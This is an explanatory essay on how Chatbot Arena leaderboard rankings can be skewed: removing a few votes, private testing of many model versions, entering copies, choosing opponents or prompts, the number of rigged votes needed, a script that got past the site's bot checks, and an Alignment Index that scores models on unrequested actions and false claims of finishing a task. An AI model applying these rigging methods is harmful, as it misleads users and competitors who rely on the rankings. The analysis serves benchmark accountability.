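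When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of the 57,477 votes in a public dataset contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to check the result. Removing just two votes changed the leader. Both were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it overtook another version of GPT-4.

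This is a worst case, since the researchers picked the two votes out of 57,477, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The leaders were also versions of the same model with nearly identical scores, so it made little difference which came first. But the result complicates one defence against rigging, Min and colleagues' filter, which discards upsets as suspicious. Both votes were upsets, so a platform's rules for cleaning its data can decide which model ranks first when scores are close.

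Huang, Shen and colleagues found a much more robust ranking in MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader. They suggest that the better questions and judges may explain the difference, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them could be larger.

### Testing in private and publishing the best

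A company can climb the leaderboard without rigging votes by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena released that April, investigated this practice. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and collected 5,800 more from the live site to look for unreleased models. Several worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study began when one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

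"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten. Meta's total was 43 including the vision leaderboard. The paper found no private versions from academic labs, and concluded that the platform had told only some developers about private testing.

LMArena replied that any developer could test as many versions as its systems had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions. That suggests the existing policy hadn't made this clear, so small labs may not have known they could.

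The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. Every score is partly luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so a company that keeps only its best score tends to keep one inflated by luck. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

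A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if the versions are equally good. For a model with 3,000 votes from evenly matched battles, the typical random error in its score is

(400 / ln 10) × 1 / √(3,000 × 0.25) ≈ 6.3 points

On average, the top score among 50 such versions would be too high by 2.25 times that amount, or about 14 points. Among ten versions, it would be about 10 points too high. Ties make the scores less noisy, which would bring the 14 points closer to 11.

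Luck therefore can't explain a 100-point gain from ten versions with that many votes. The versions would have to differ in how much voters liked them, and the company would be picking the favorite. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is less of a benefit to competitors who didn't know they could do the same, or to users whose needs differ from those of Arena voters.

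Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena answered that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Now that Arena ranks by raw score, those 17 points would move a model past four others.

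LMArena also said that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes from after its release. If a model had an 11-point bias from 3,000 earlier votes, and those votes stayed in the record, about 6.6 points of the bias would remain when the label came off, close to the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

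When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted the model with the Arena score of a different, experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to human voters. The ranking could mislead without any vote rigging, because people had honestly preferred a model that they couldn't download. Singh and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that the platform didn't guarantee that the ranked model matched the public one.

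### Who gets the data

Developers who serve their own models can also learn from the battles by collecting the prompts that users send. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and the biggest labs tend to have several of them.

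LMArena accused the researchers of badly undercounting open models, reporting a share of 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The researchers' figure covers only fully open-source models, and they counted open-weight models separately. Their estimates for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. Both sides therefore agree that proprietary models received about 60% of the data.

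To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which they described as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. The objection to the figure is fair, but ArenaHard's results closely track the Arena's, so training on Arena data would probably help there too. The training did little for the model's performance on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mainly learned what scores well on this kind of test.

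The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the platform listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep scores based on old opponents and prompts, which makes them harder to compare with newer models. LMArena didn't dispute the count in its reply, and said it would mark retired models clearly.

### Entering copies

Banning private tests wouldn't stop a company from publicly entering near-copies of a model and hoping that one gets lucky. Hays, Li and colleagues proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that this can benefit the company even if every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, which gives the company another chance at a high score. Adding a copy also changes the competition for every other model, but they showed that this effect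 is small when each pair of models has enough votes.

By the same rough calculation as before, one extra copy raises a company's best score by an average of three or four points if each copy has 3,000 votes, and by about one point if each has 43,000. At most three points separate sixth place from tenth, so even one extra copy could move a company up several places. Copying helps only if the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first in some category that the company cares about, such as open-weight or low-cost models.

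Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each company first ranks its own models. If the votes put any of them in a different order, the platform gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had entered its two identical Aya models and ranked copy A above copy B. If A scored 1,069 and B 1,052, A would keep its score, which it would have earned without B. If B had the higher score, both would get 1,052, so in neither case would entering B raise Cohere's best score.

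The protection isn't perfect, because adding B slightly changes A's score. The most a company could gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes would halve it. A company could also try to evade the rule by entering a copy under another firm's name. The remedy doesn't address rigged votes, because the platform still calculates the scores from whatever votes it has.

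Adding copies of someone else's model can also raise a model's rank. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they looked for another model that the target beat unusually easily and its rivals didn't, then added ten copies of that model. One target rose from 19th to fourth, though most gained between one and seven places. These gains come from the choice of opponents rather than luck, because real models have particular strengths and weaknesses that a single score can't capture.

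They also showed that an attacker can exploit those strengths by choosing the prompts. If a model does especially well in Korean, its supporters can ask every question in Korean and vote honestly. They don't need to identify the models, and a test for malicious voting wouldn't detect them because their votes are honest.

### What more votes do to the cost of rigging

Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, but the text leaderboard that November used only about 9.2 million, and votes on images or video don't make it harder to rig. The 9.2 million votes were more than five times as many as in Min and colleagues' simulations. But the number of models on the list grew from 129 to 427 over the same period, so the average model's record grew only from about 26,000 battles to 43,000.

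This affects the number of votes needed to rig the ranking. If a model has won half its battles against opponents of equal strength, an attacker must add wins equal to about 2.1% of its existing battles to raise its score by 7 points, the gap between first and second place. The table assumes that the opponents' scores stay fixed, that the attacker always recognises the target, and that all the attacker's votes are counted.

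| Battles on the target's record | Extra wins needed | Battles to enter if the target appears in 20% | Battles to enter if it appears in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42 | 210 | 4,200 |
| 10,000 | 206 | 1,030 | 20,600 |
| 43,000 | 890 | 4,450 | 89,000 |

A new model has a short record and may also appear far more often than other models. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a script that got past the live site's bot checks and sent it 100 prompts. The script voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Two Yi-Lightning models, which came out two days later, together wrote 20% of the answers, so each must have appeared in about one battle in five.

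An attacker promoting a new model could therefore need only a few hundred battles, compared with tens of thousands for an established one. LMArena used to publish scores for models it had tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, the lowest count in the table. At that point a model's margin of error is about 15 points in either direction, so a 7-point boost from rigging would look like chance. If the attacker stopped there, the 42 extra wins would add only about a third of a point by the time the model had 43,000 battles, but the company behind the model would already have had its launch publicity.

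Fleisig and colleagues likewise found that models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had been in more battles. They also tested a simpler form of omnipresent rigging, in which the attacker votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the dataset. The average model in that dataset had only about 3,600 battles, so these results apply better to rigging for new models than for established ones.

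### Arena's business and its newer measures

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. It launched a paid evaluation service for AI labs and other businesses in September 2025, and in June 2026 it announced annualised revenue of $100 million (*$100M in eight months*). In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

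When LMArena announced its first big funding round in 2025, it promised to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space." It now earns revenue from customers whose scores it also publishes, and its decisions about how often to show each model or when to retire it can affect those scores. The revenue doesn't prove that LMArena has broken its promise.

Arena is also moving beyond votes on pairs of answers. It now measures how well models work as agents on tasks such as coding and document analysis, and in October it introduced an Alignment Index. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index covers whether models take actions that users didn't ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models led the preliminary results, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

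If Arena scores models on what they do in a session instead of on users' votes, dishonest voting alone can't change the result. But users still choose the tasks, so a company's supporters could submit tasks that its model handles well.
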